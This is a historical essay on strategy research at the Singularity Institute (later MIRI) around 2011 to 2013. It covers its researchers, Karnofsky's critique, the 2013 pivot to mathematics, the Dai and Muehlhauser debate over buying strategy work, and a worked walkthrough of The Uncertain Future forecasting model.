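# Researchers who left strategy work at the Singularity Institute around 2013

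## Strategy work at the Singularity Institute before 2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Most of its theoretical work was about how to build such a machine safely. A few staff and visitors instead studied when advanced AI might arrive, how its arrival might go, and what people could usefully do beforehand. The institute came to call this strategic research. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013. That year it turned to mathematics, and by then several of the people who had done strategy work were working elsewhere or soon would be.

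Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first stated purpose, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary source, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having humane values. The wording later softened. In 2009 OpenCog, an open-source AI project that the institute sponsored, described the institute as developing safe AI software and raising awareness of AI's dangers and benefits. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as making sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", whoever created it. That change made room for strategy work, because making AI turn out well in anyone's hands requires some idea of who will build it and when, as well as how to build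 it.

By 2011 the institute did research, ran the Singularity Summit, and taught rationality, meaning methods for reasoning well under uncertainty. The Summit was an annual conference that had started at Stanford in 2006 and now drew about 1,000 people. The institute taught rationality through two summer courses and through LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky had set up in 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, justified teaching rationality at an AI organisation by arguing that nobody can run a trial intelligence explosion and learn from the result, so people have to get their predictions right in advance.

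### The intelligence explosion and three kinds of research

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve themselves. Human engineers build better AI systems until one is better than they are at designing AI. That system can then improve itself, and the improved version is an even better designer. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, wrote in the plan's opening letter that this "could quickly lead to vastly more intelligent agents". Both the possibility and the speed needed supporting arguments, and the strategy researchers worked on how fast the loop would run, among other questions.

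In a statement of its plans for that year, MIRI (2013) sorted its past research into three kinds.

Expository research meant writing clear accounts of ideas that specialists already held but had expressed only in conversations and on mailing lists. One of MIRI's examples is *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

Strategic research meant working out how technologies would develop and which actions available today would help most. MIRI's examples include *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, a 2009 conference paper by Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues. The paper introduced The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a user's probability estimates into a forecast for human-level AI.

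Friendly AI research was the technical work on a self-improving AI whose values would stay humane. It was part philosophy and part mathematics. On the philosophical side, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addresses what such an AI should take human values to be.

Strategy was not clearly separated from the institute's other work in this period. In February 2011 Jasen Murray, then in charge of the institute's visiting fellows, and some of his colleagues explained their activities to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2011) recorded them under four headings, none of which was strategy: theory for a future Friendly AI, publishing for prestige and academic contact, "evangelism", and Vassar's wish to organise good thinkers around problems outside AI. Salamon and Carl Shulman, who are central to what follows, are mentioned in connection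 with publishing, because they were trying to get the group's ideas into academia wherever they would fit.

At the time, nobody drew much of a distinction between finding out something new about the future of AI and writing up what colleagues already believed. If anything, the new director, Muehlhauser, emphasized the writing up. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded soon after his appointment, he estimated that the conceptual work was already done for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had yet written. Forecasting was the last of four research tasks in the plan of August 2011. It involved estimating the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can) and modeling the routes to an intelligence explosion.

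### Who did it, and on what terms

The known authors of strategy work up to 2011 fit in a short table.

| Person | Position at the institute | Strategy work |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon | Salaried staff | Co-author of *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*; academic outreach |
| Carl Shulman | Visiting fellow and volunteer; staff researcher from the end of summer 2011 | Papers on AI arms races and on software copies of human minds |
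| Steve Rayhawk | Researcher with board and a stipend | First author of *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*; survey of AGI research |
| Michael Anissimov | Media director from 2009 | Co-author of the same paper |
| Thomas McCabe | Visiting fellow | Co-author of the same paper |
| Rolf Nelson | Visiting fellow | Co-author of the same paper |
| Steven Kaas | Unclear | First author of a 2010 paper on the economics of software minds |

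Kaj Sotala joins the list in 2012, with a paper on AI predictions that he wrote with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford.

Some of these positions come from title pages, which should be read with some care. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) lists him as a "MIRI Visiting Fellow", but the institute did not take the name MIRI until 2013. Someone there evidently reset the older papers after the name change. Other evidence supports the position given for Shulman. Karnofsky's list of the four full-time employees in February 2011 does not include him, and Muehlhauser dated Shulman's hiring to the end of that summer, after "lots of volunteer work" that included several papers.

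Karnofsky also recorded rough pay figures. Yudkowsky made about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. Rayhawk got room, board and $1,500 a month. Salamon's salary and Rayhawk's stipend together came to $54,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the institute's total spending of around $500,000, and neither worked only on strategy. Shulman's hiring in 2011 would have raised that share, but strategy work was never a separate department.

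The Friendly AI side was no bigger. In a late 2011 LessWrong thread, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, one commenter attributed most of the work in that area to Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff, and acknowledged that the institute had no PhDs on staff. A commenter on *SIAI: An Examination*, an outsider's review of the institute, described the two men's AI work as a separate "box" from the Summit and the visiting fellows.

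Technical research drew in outsiders more easily than strategy work did. Yudkowsky's posts about open problems in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) had attracted a crowd on LessWrong, some of whom became research associates, a looser tie than employment. The August 2011 plan called for another four to eight associates in AI, decision theory and related fields. When a participant in the thread suggested that open discussion of strategy could build a similar pool, Muehlhauser doubted it. He thought people took to decision theory because they could see results, whereas with strategy "we may never know" whether a different choice would have worked out better, or at least not for another five years.

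One participant replied to Muehlhauser that the decision theory results were themselves so tenuous that they mostly clarified the question. Another described researchers at Oxford who sometimes sat around a whiteboard with strange ideas about containing an AI, and felt they were making progress when one sounded more promising than usual. Muehlhauser granted that this changed his attitude a bit, though he still worried that readers without the background would think the institute crazy. His original doubt was about what attracts people and how they can tell they have succeeded, so it does not show that strategy work was worth less.

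The lesser-known authors disappear from the record early. Rayhawk last appears in Karnofsky's notes of February 2011; he had been surveying the AGI literature and, according to a correction by Murray, had moved on to a demonstration for a conference at Google. Kaas appears on the 2010 paper, with no later sign of work at the institute, and Nelson appears only on the 2009 title page. McCabe was signing his messages from Yale's mathematics department in December 2009, and he promoted the Summits on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, up to the San Francisco meeting of August 2010. These gaps prove little about any of the men, but nothing places them at the institute in 2013, so they cannot be counted among the people driven out by the turn to mathematics.

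### The visiting fellows

McCabe and Nelson came in through the visiting fellows programme, the usual route into strategy work for outsiders. The programme grew out of a summer internship that the institute first ran in 2008. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers lived and worked together in a large house in Santa Clara, California. That December, Salamon opened the programme to applicants all year round in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). The institute paid for room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but provided no other stipend. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) allowed stays of one week to three months.

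Salamon's list of projects from 2009 shows how varied the work was. Fellows might edit and publicise The Uncertain Future, plan a popular book or tidy up the LessWrong wiki. They might also write academic papers on how quickly AI would pass from human level to far beyond it, on the economics of AI software engineering, or on what share of the goals an AI could easily end up with would be foreign to human values. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows*, a Swedish software developer described spending five weeks of his holiday at the institute in 2009. He had worked on the Summit's website, on The Uncertain Future and on papers with Shulman and another participant, Nick Tarleton.

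By February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, and its organisers thought it had almost paid for itself in donations. Murray told Karnofsky that it would end in its current form that March. A "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it in June, and Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. The main route into strategy work therefore closed almost two years before the institute made mathematics its priority.

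### Oxford, CFAR and GiveWell

Three other organisations come into the later careers.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, another secondary source, it opened in 2005 with money from the futurist James Martin, at first focused largely on the ethics of human enhancement, turned more towards AI from about 2011, and closed in April 2024. The two institutes were close from early on. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shulman all contributed to the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Muehlhauser called the Oxford researchers "frequent collaborators".

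The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that teaches reasoning and decision-making, took over the rationality training. The August 2011 plan already included a separate organisation for this, which the staff called "Rationality Org" until it got its proper name in spring 2012.

GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation, researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In 2011 he told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was "a pretty long way from sold" on their team and approach. GiveWell Labs, a side project of GiveWell, later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded a good deal of work on AI risk, some of it at MIRI.

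People in this small community often belonged to two organisations at once. When the economist Robin Hanson gave his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* at the 2012 Summit, the moderator introduced him as a professor at George Mason University, a research associate of FHI and the chief scientist of a software company. Because he was a professor at George Mason, readers are unlikely to think the FHI title meant he had moved to Oxford. They could more easily make that mistake about a research associate without a professorship.

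Departures from the Singularity Institute can be hard to date because a person's last salary, last title and last strategy work may fall in different years. Vassar gave up his salary late in 2011 to start a medical company but kept the title of president. According to the MIRI timeline, he stepped down in 2012. Anissimov left the staff in January 2013 and carried on as a volunteer. Shulman wrote papers with Bostrom, who was at Oxford, while working for the institute in California, so their joint work doesn't show that Shulman moved to Oxford. MIRI still listed Salamon as a director on its board in May 2026.

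## Why the institute put mathematics first in 2013

The Singularity Institute moved to mathematics in steps over eleven months. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell publicly criticised the institute in May 2012. The institute ran a mathematics workshop in November, sold its conference in December and renamed itself MIRI in January 2013. It did not announce until April how it would divide its effort between mathematics and strategy.

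### Karnofsky's critique, May 2012

Karnofsky had told the institute's staff a year earlier that they had not convinced him. On 11 May 2012 he explained why in a long post on LessWrong. Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute to donors and advised anyone who accepted his arguments to save their money for a future organisation working on threats to human survival. He thought withholding donations would probably do more for the institute's own mission than giving them.

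A LessWrong user reposted the part about competence for separate discussion, as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. The complaint most relevant to research was that the institute did so little of it. Its staff wanted to build a Friendly AI, or at least develop the theory for one, but they seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and, in Yudkowsky's case, books for a popular audience. Publications per person looked low. Karnofsky could find no goals for measuring the staff's performance, apart from basic ones like a new website and vague ones like more papers. He was also unimpressed by the endorsements, and suspected that the two best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not share the institute's views. He also pointed to a 2009 theft that cost the institute $118,803, or 22% of that year's budget.

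He wanted the staff to submit to some outside test. He suggested that they could win better endorsements or produce innovations that anyone would recognise as good, preferably ones with commercial value.

Muehlhauser saw a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and mostly agreed with it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but never answered in clear writing. He and others were franker in the comments. Muehlhauser recalled that when he took over as director he phoned the institute's advisors, and most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he was unable to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Another commenter remembered that the points system for visiting fellows rewarded conference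 papers and popularity on LessWrong but gave no points for improving the organisation.

The turn to mathematics was at most a partial answer to Karnofsky. An outsider can check a theorem more easily than a forecast, so mathematics would supply the sort of test he had asked for. But although he gave the institute a reason to show results, he gave it no reason to prefer mathematics to strategy, and he had not asked for more Friendly AI theory. He thought there was over a 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up meaningless or irrelevant, and that the institute's approach might even increase the danger.

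### The first mathematics workshop, November 2012

Six months later, four people met for a week at the institute's headquarters in Berkeley. MIRI later listed them as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the organisers mainly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether it could make any progress on the problem. They saw only a small chance of a significant result in one week. The participants believed they had achieved one, enough for one to three papers.

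The result concerns the logician Alfred Tarski's proof, from the 1930s, that a consistent formal language strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express a sentence amounting to "this sentence is false", which can be neither true nor false. The four participants assigned probabilities to sentences, where Tarski had considered only true and false. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), a careful version of this avoids many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference and gives what seemed to be the first definition of truth that a system can use to reason about itself. The group also used it to develop a set theory in which any property determines a set, a principle that ordinary set theory gives up because it leads to contradictions.

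An organisation worried about AI cared about this because a self-improving AI has to reason about its own reasoning. MIRI's standard example of the difficulty is the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI acts only after it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It designs a better successor, which will follow the same rule and use the same system T. The AI cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, because a useful successor will think of things that it cannot. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe. That guarantee has the form "if T proves P, then P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules it out in all the cases where it would help, because T can prove such a statement only if T can already prove P. In symbols, with □P for "T proves P":

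if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

So the AI can trust the successor only on actions that the AI has already proved safe itself. It could instead approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since the AI's own system, T, can often prove that a weaker system is trustworthy. But that successor would then have to approve one with a still weaker system, and a long chain of self-improvements would lose reasoning power at every step.

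The November result suggested that probabilities might ease the limits set by Löb's theorem, as they had eased those set by Tarski's. In March 2013 nobody had explored this idea yet, and MIRI scheduled a second, longer workshop for April.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012), which teaches business and technology leaders about fast-moving technologies, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the singularity.org domain. Muehlhauser said in the press release that the money would help the institute expand its technical research, and that he was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

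He gave supporters a longer explanation in the December newsletter. He wrote that the institute had largely spent twelve years building a movement, and that it was time to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." There were now enough supporters to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to pay them. The Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the rationality training and the Summit was gone, which left the institute with research.

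"Research" could still have meant strategy. The institute counted more than 30 papers, and Muehlhauser later said that most of its publications were about strategy. But most of the proceeds from the Summit went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", which the institute's other programmes could not use. The institute also announced four new research associates, who were interested in mathematics, formal proof and the design of safe AI. Two of them, Herreshoff and Bárász, came straight from the November workshop. Bárász was also one of eight donors who put up $115,000 in matching funds for that winter's appeal, which raised a total of $230,000. MIRI dated its decision to put mathematics first to the planning sessions of January to March 2013, but by then it had already set money aside for technical work.

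The new name is weaker evidence of a change of direction than it looks. When MIRI (2013) announced it on 30 January, it explained that the sale required a new name to prevent confusion with Singularity University. It said that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" reflected "shifting priorities toward more technical research", but also that it had deliberately chosen a vague name. Researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name, and that an organisation's activities can change.

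Two people in non-research jobs left during these months. Michael Vassar, the president, left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that searched the medical literature for individual patients. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* links the company to Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and to $500,000 from Thiel. Vassar had been off the payroll for about a year when the Summit was sold, so the sale did not cause him to leave.

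Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013. In his case, MIRI attributed the departure to the sale of the Summit, which he had helped build up, and to major changes in how the institute would deal with the public. Although Anissimov had co-written a strategy paper in 2009, the work he lost was in publicity.

### The strategy post of April 2013

On 13 April Muehlhauser published MIRI's strategy for the year on its blog. He and his colleagues had spent dozens of hours planning and had consulted more than 20 outside advisors. They had decided to put less effort into public outreach and to shift their research to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

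MIRI doubted that further outreach would achieve much, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was doing more of it, a new centre at Cambridge was starting to, and both had the prestige of a university. Expository research, which writes up what specialists already know, also got little money, because much of it already existed and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and a book by Nick Bostrom were on the way.

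MIRI wrote that more strategic research would have high value "if it is of high quality". Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of January to March on strategic research into the economics of an intelligence explosion. Even so, MIRI planned to spend only a minority of the year's research budget on strategy. It didn't give a figure for the share, but it gave three reasons for the decision.

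The first reason was that good strategy work is hard to buy. According to MIRI, very few people have both the knowledge and the analytic ability to do it, and newcomers struggle to catch up because hardly anyone has written up the existing analysis clearly. The post contains no evidence for this, such as failed searches or disappointing commissions, but Muehlhauser supplied some later when questioned.

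MIRI's next reason was comparative advantage, the idea that an organisation should do the work where its lead over others is greatest. MIRI said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI theory, and that its workshops had made it the place where people interested in the subject met. Both claims are plausible, given how few people worked on it. But if only a handful of people in the world could do strategy work, as MIRI's first reason held, and two of them worked for MIRI, then it had an advantage in strategy too. The better argument for leaving strategy to others was that Oxford was already doing it, and MIRI did welcome Bostrom's work in the same passage.

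MIRI's third reason was that mathematics attracts academic attention more easily. Strategic research crosses disciplines, requires speculation, and rests on assumptions that many academics reject. Two of MIRI's examples are the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, and the fragility of value, the claim that leaving out even a small part of what people care about could ruin the result. The Löbian obstacle is a question about formal systems, and a mathematician can find it interesting without believing that AI is dangerous or even possible.

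MIRI gave an example of mathematicians engaging with its work. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of a recent result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. That is a striking response for a small nonprofit, but it is a single episode, reported by MIRI, which benefited from it. MIRI did not say what Gowers thought of the result, and commenting on a draft takes far less commitment than spending a year on the problem.

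MIRI gave the first and third reasons again for ranking mathematics above the philosophy of Friendly AI. It also hoped the philosophical problems would one day become mathematical ones, as happened when Claude Shannon gave "information" an exact definition.

MIRI then expected to hold more workshops, usually with four to eight people and at about $5,000 each. Its plan did not call for strategy researchers to leave. It might also hire mathematicians, but money was short and workshops were a quicker way to learn what worked. A 2012 comment under Karnofsky's post had put the salary of everyone at the institute except Yudkowsky at between $42,000 and $48,000, so one salary would have paid for eight or nine workshops.

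### Dai and Muehlhauser on whether strategy was hard to buy

Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who had devised his own decision theory, thought MIRI had its priorities backwards. He was worried about Friendly AI research itself. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* he had pointed out that even investigating whether a Friendly AI is feasible could be dangerous if the investigators were not very rational. They might overrate their abilities or refuse to abandon years of work. Some might leave and use what they had learned in their own AI projects. He and Muehlhauser discussed the matter in the comments around the beginning of September 2013.

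Dai argued that too few talented people worked on strategy and that he could see no harm in recruiting more, whereas people who came for the Friendly AI problems might end up making AI more capable. He said that all MIRI's workshops were about Friendly AI and that it was making "almost no efforts" to interest anyone in strategy. Muehlhauser thought this was unfair. He replied that he himself wrote strategic analyses and interviewed experts, and that MIRI had been paying Shulman for years to do mostly strategic research.

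Muehlhauser then wrote that MIRI's strategy meetings very quickly turned to arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. Dai asked whether he was the only one who found this crazy. He argued that if those two would not write, other people should redo the thinking, even if they repeated many of the same steps. Newcomers only had to catch up with what was public. Knowledge that only two people had did nothing to build a research community, he argued, and he doubted that it was a good guide even for MIRI, because outsiders could not check it. He concluded that publishable strategy work was not especially hard to buy, and that MIRI was discouraging people by telling them it was.

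Muehlhauser agreed about the problem but not the remedy. He had been trying to get this material onto paper since he arrived in April 2011. More pay would not make Yudkowsky or Shulman write faster. He had paid people to talk to them and write up notes, but that had mostly failed unless he did the writing himself, which he had no time to do. The few others who could do it well, such as Nick Beckstead at Oxford, already had better things to do. He believed that Dai, an outsider starting afresh, could reinvent much of what the insiders knew, but he was unsure about almost everyone else.

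Dai did get one correction. The April post questioned the value of further expository work, and Dai pointed out that Muehlhauser had worked hard to get experts to write things up. Muehlhauser admitted that he had meant only basic expository work that 20 or more people could produce cheaply, and he added the words "of the kind we can easily purchase" to the post.

He also suggested that people would produce strategy writing faster if they lowered their standards, and as an experiment he promised a "quick and dirty" post of his own on one strategic question. He later judged that the experiment had apparently failed, though one reader told him the post had been useful.

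Dai and Muehlhauser never properly debated the value of academic attention. Dai did not dispute that mathematics attracts it more easily, but he questioned whether attention for Friendly AI mathematics did any good, and if so, whether it did as much good as attention for strategy would. Muehlhauser answered that this came from a deeper disagreement, which they would discuss when Dai came to town.

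Muehlhauser also argued, in another LessWrong discussion that year, that mathematics might eventually produce more strategists than strategy work would. Technical problems attract exceptionally able young people, he wrote, and some of them later turn to strategic questions. His example was Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. Christiano first became interested because he liked the problem of using cryptography to confine an AI. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman, and by 2013 Muehlhauser considered him one of the most useful strategists in the field.

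Muehlhauser repeated the general point to Karnofsky in October 2013, in a discussion that Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). By then he was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book and bringing in some of the workshop participants. He added that some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than any other kind, would become clear only to people who were trying to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky's reason was that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should do it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who took part, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, however intelligent they were.

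Muehlhauser has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether money could get Yudkowsky's and Shulman's knowledge onto paper. His is the only first-hand account, but he had tried several methods and could explain how each had failed. Dai accepted the account and built his own argument on it.

It is much less clear whether MIRI could have bought useful strategy work from other people. Dai offered himself as a counterexample, since he found it fairly easy to write strategic posts and LessWrong received them well. Muehlhauser thought insiders had already had most of those ideas. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Dai's point that the ideas should be public. There was some interest in them. Muehlhauser felt that one of his strategic pieces got little response when he copied it from MIRI's blog to LessWrong, but Dai pointed out that it had drawn 11 comments there and none on the blog.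 MIRI had tested mathematics with a week-long workshop of four people. Dai suggested workshops on strategy too, and Muehlhauser did not claim to have tried one.

In 2013, the benefits of mathematics for strategy were still only a prediction. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned about strategy from its technical work so far, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long." Christiano is a real example, but he is only one, and he fits Muehlhauser's argument awkwardly. An interesting technical problem brought him in, but by Muehlhauser's own account he became a strategist through 200 hours of conversation with Shulman, because so much of what Shulman knew was not available to read.

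## Anna Salamon: from forecasting to rationality training

Anna Salamon started at the Singularity Institute in 2008 and was soon working on a tool for forecasting advanced AI. In 2011 she took on a different problem, which was that people found it hard to think clearly about the dangers of AI at all. That work grew into an organisation, which by May 2012 was called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI announced its shift to mathematics eleven months later.

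### The Uncertain Future

The credits for the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* software list seven people as its main developers in the summer of 2008. Five of them, including Salamon, also wrote *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, and the other two were Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. The five presented their paper near Barcelona in July 2009, and the institute announced the release of the *Uncertain Future* website that December. Neither the credits nor the paper lists individual contributions, so it is unclear which ideas were Salamon's.

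In the paper, Rayhawk and colleagues criticized most futurists for predicting AI by telling one story or extending one trend. They cited psychological research showing that even experts put too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Ray Kurzweil, for example, had published ranges of dates for AI without attaching probabilities to them.

As a remedy, they split the question into parts, asked users for a probability distribution on each part, and had a computer combine the answers. Many users then found that the story they had in mind carried less than half of their own total probability. For example, a story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%.

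Splitting the question also helped people use each other's knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could read experts' estimates next to the entry box and adopt them. Two people who expected AI to arrive at different times could find which part of the question they disagreed on and argue about that.

### How the website turned answers into dates

The site asked when "human-level AI" would arrive, meaning a program that could solve problems, make plans and pursue real goals about as well as a person, but need not be conscious or have a sense of humour. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* describes four groups of questions: whether such an AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if life went on as usual, how a catastrophe would affect the timing, and how smarter researchers would affect it.

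The example below follows the calculation through. All of its inputs are illustrative. They are neither the site's default values nor anyone's forecast.

**Brain-like AI.** The first calculation concerned AI made by copying the brain in software, which the site called neuromorphic. Its programmers would not need to understand how intelligence works, only to copy the biology in enough detail. *A5 Math*, one of the site's technical notes, gives the rule:

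P(brain-like AI by year t) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough brain knowledge by t)

If a user thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is possible in principle, that probability stays the same every year, while the other two rise over time.

Hardware is sufficient once the best-funded project can afford the computing power that a brain-like AI needs. If the user's middle guesses are 10²⁰ operations per second for the AI and a $10⁹ budget for the project, it can buy enough hardware when a dollar buys at least 10¹¹ operations per second.

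Both guesses are uncertain, so the site represented them with lognormal distributions, which are bell curves over the logarithm of a quantity. These suit someone who might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the standard deviation is 1.2 powers of ten for the computing requirement and 0.5 for the money, then for the ratio it is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 powers of ten.

If a dollar buys 10¹¹ operations per second in 2030, the chance of having enough hardware that year is 50%. If it buys 2 × 10¹² in 2050, which is one standard deviation (1.3 powers of ten) above the middle guess, the chance is 84%. Unlike this part of the example, the real program treated the future price of computing as uncertain and let Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) level off gradually.

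The user chose a lognormal curve for brain knowledge too, measured in years since 1950, when serious work on AI began. If the middle guess is 2050, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm, the chance of knowing enough by 2030 is 23%. This is because ln(80/100)/0.3 is about −0.74, and 23% of a bell curve lies below that point.

**Other kinds of AI.** The site did not break down AI designed without copying the brain. The user simply drew a curve for its arrival. *A6 Math* combines the two routes by adding their probabilities and subtracting the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

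P(either) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

With a middle guess of 2080 for the other route and a standard deviation of 0.4, the example gives these results, rounded at each step.

| Illustrative probability by | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware | 50% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Enough brain knowledge | 23% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Brain-like AI | 9% | 34% | 43% | 52% |
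| Other AI | 11% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Either kind | 19% | 51% | 62% | 72% |

The bottom row is a distribution over dates. This user should put even odds on human-level AI by about 2050, provided nothing interrupts or speeds up research.

The user next estimated how often to expect a nuclear war, or some other disaster, bad enough to set back science worldwide. If the rate is 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 0.25% for all other disasters combined, the chance of at least one disaster in the 40 years from 2010 to 2050 is 1 − e^(−0.0075 × 40), or 26%.

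The actual calculation in *A8 Math* also allowed for uncertainty about how dangerous the world is. The program drew a level of "disaster-proneness" once, kept it for the whole period, and then averaged the results over all possible levels. This matters because the risks in different years are not independent. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a war within 60 years is 24%, compared with 26% at a fixed 0.5%, because much of the extra danger falls in worlds where war was already likely.

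**Smarter researchers.** Salamon and her colleagues also allowed for technologies that make scientists more capable. One was iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique in which a laboratory selects embryos for their genes, turns their cells into sperm and eggs, and repeats the process without waiting for the embryos to become adults. *A9 Math* converts the effect into "research years". The program started with 100,000 ordinary researchers, added those born through embryo selection once they turned 20, and multiplied the total by a factor for all other enhancements.

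If 10,000 selected people each do the work of five ordinary researchers, they add the equivalent of 50,000 researchers to a base of 100,000. If other enhancements make everybody 1.2 times as productive, one calendar year contains 1.2 × 150,000/100,000 = 1.8 research years. The program then read the AI curve by research time instead of calendar time. If ten extra research years have built up by 2050, the chance of AI by 2050 becomes the curve's value for 2060, rising from 51% to 62%.

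For the final graph, *A10 Math* combines the probabilities of AI and disaster using the same formula as before. For 2050, this gives 0.62 + 0.26 − 0.62 × 0.26, or a 72% chance that AI or a catastrophe will have ended business as usual by then.

A user could easily misread that graph or the one before it. The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* describes the AI curve as already allowing for disasters that halt research, but the mathematical note on the same step includes only the speed-up. If the note is right, 62% is the chance of AI by 2050 if no disaster halts research, and the overall chance is between 46% and 62%, depending on how often the disaster would come first.

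### How far to trust the forecast

The program multiplied the probabilities of the user's answers as though they were independent. This was its weakest assumption, and The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that it is wrong. For example, the hardware and the brain scanning both become harder if a working copy of the brain needs every individual neuron, and easier if a coarse copy is enough. Two conditions that each have a 50% chance will both hold 25% of the time if they are unrelated, but 50% of the time if they always occur together. The team concluded that their model gave too little probability to both very early AI and long stagnation.

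The two routes to AI have the same problem, although the FAQ does not mention it. They can't be independent, because both fail if AI is impossible in principle. Suppose the 42% for other kinds of AI by 2070 already includes the user's 20% doubt that any AI is possible. Applying that doubt once to both routes gives a 67% chance of AI by 2070, while the site's formula gives 72%. The error is modest here, but it grows as the user becomes more doubtful.

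The choice of questions also has gaps. In the model, enhancement speeds up AI research but not the development of new dangers or of enhancement itself. The FAQ assumed that people would build AI either by copying the brain or by working from a theory of intelligence. The large neural networks behind the leading AI systems of the 2020s belong in the second group only because they are not copies of a brain.

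Rayhawk and colleagues called the site an early trial and hoped to replace it with a platform where many people could build and connect models. They had designed it partly as an educational tool, and it is easier to defend as one. It could show users that their beliefs were inconsistent, for example when their overall guess about AI differed wildly from the total of the parts. But it could not improve the guesses themselves. The FAQ warned that people are generally overconfident and that anyone who started from the default values would probably adjust them too little. A good forecast still depended on how well the user reasoned, which became Salamon's next subject.

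### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Before turning to rationality training, Salamon worked on a general case for taking advanced AI seriously. *The Intelligence Explosion*, her extended abstract with Nick Bostrom from January 2011, set out to explain which assumptions make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence supports them and why it matters. Her coauthor on the finished chapter was Muehlhauser rather than Bostrom. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, Muehlhauser announced that they had completed it for an academic volume from Springer, and he had put a preprint online by 31 March 2012.

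Muehlhauser and Salamon began by claiming that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, but they did not name a year. They listed things that could speed up progress, such as cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and others that could slow it, such as an end to Moore's law or the collapse of society.

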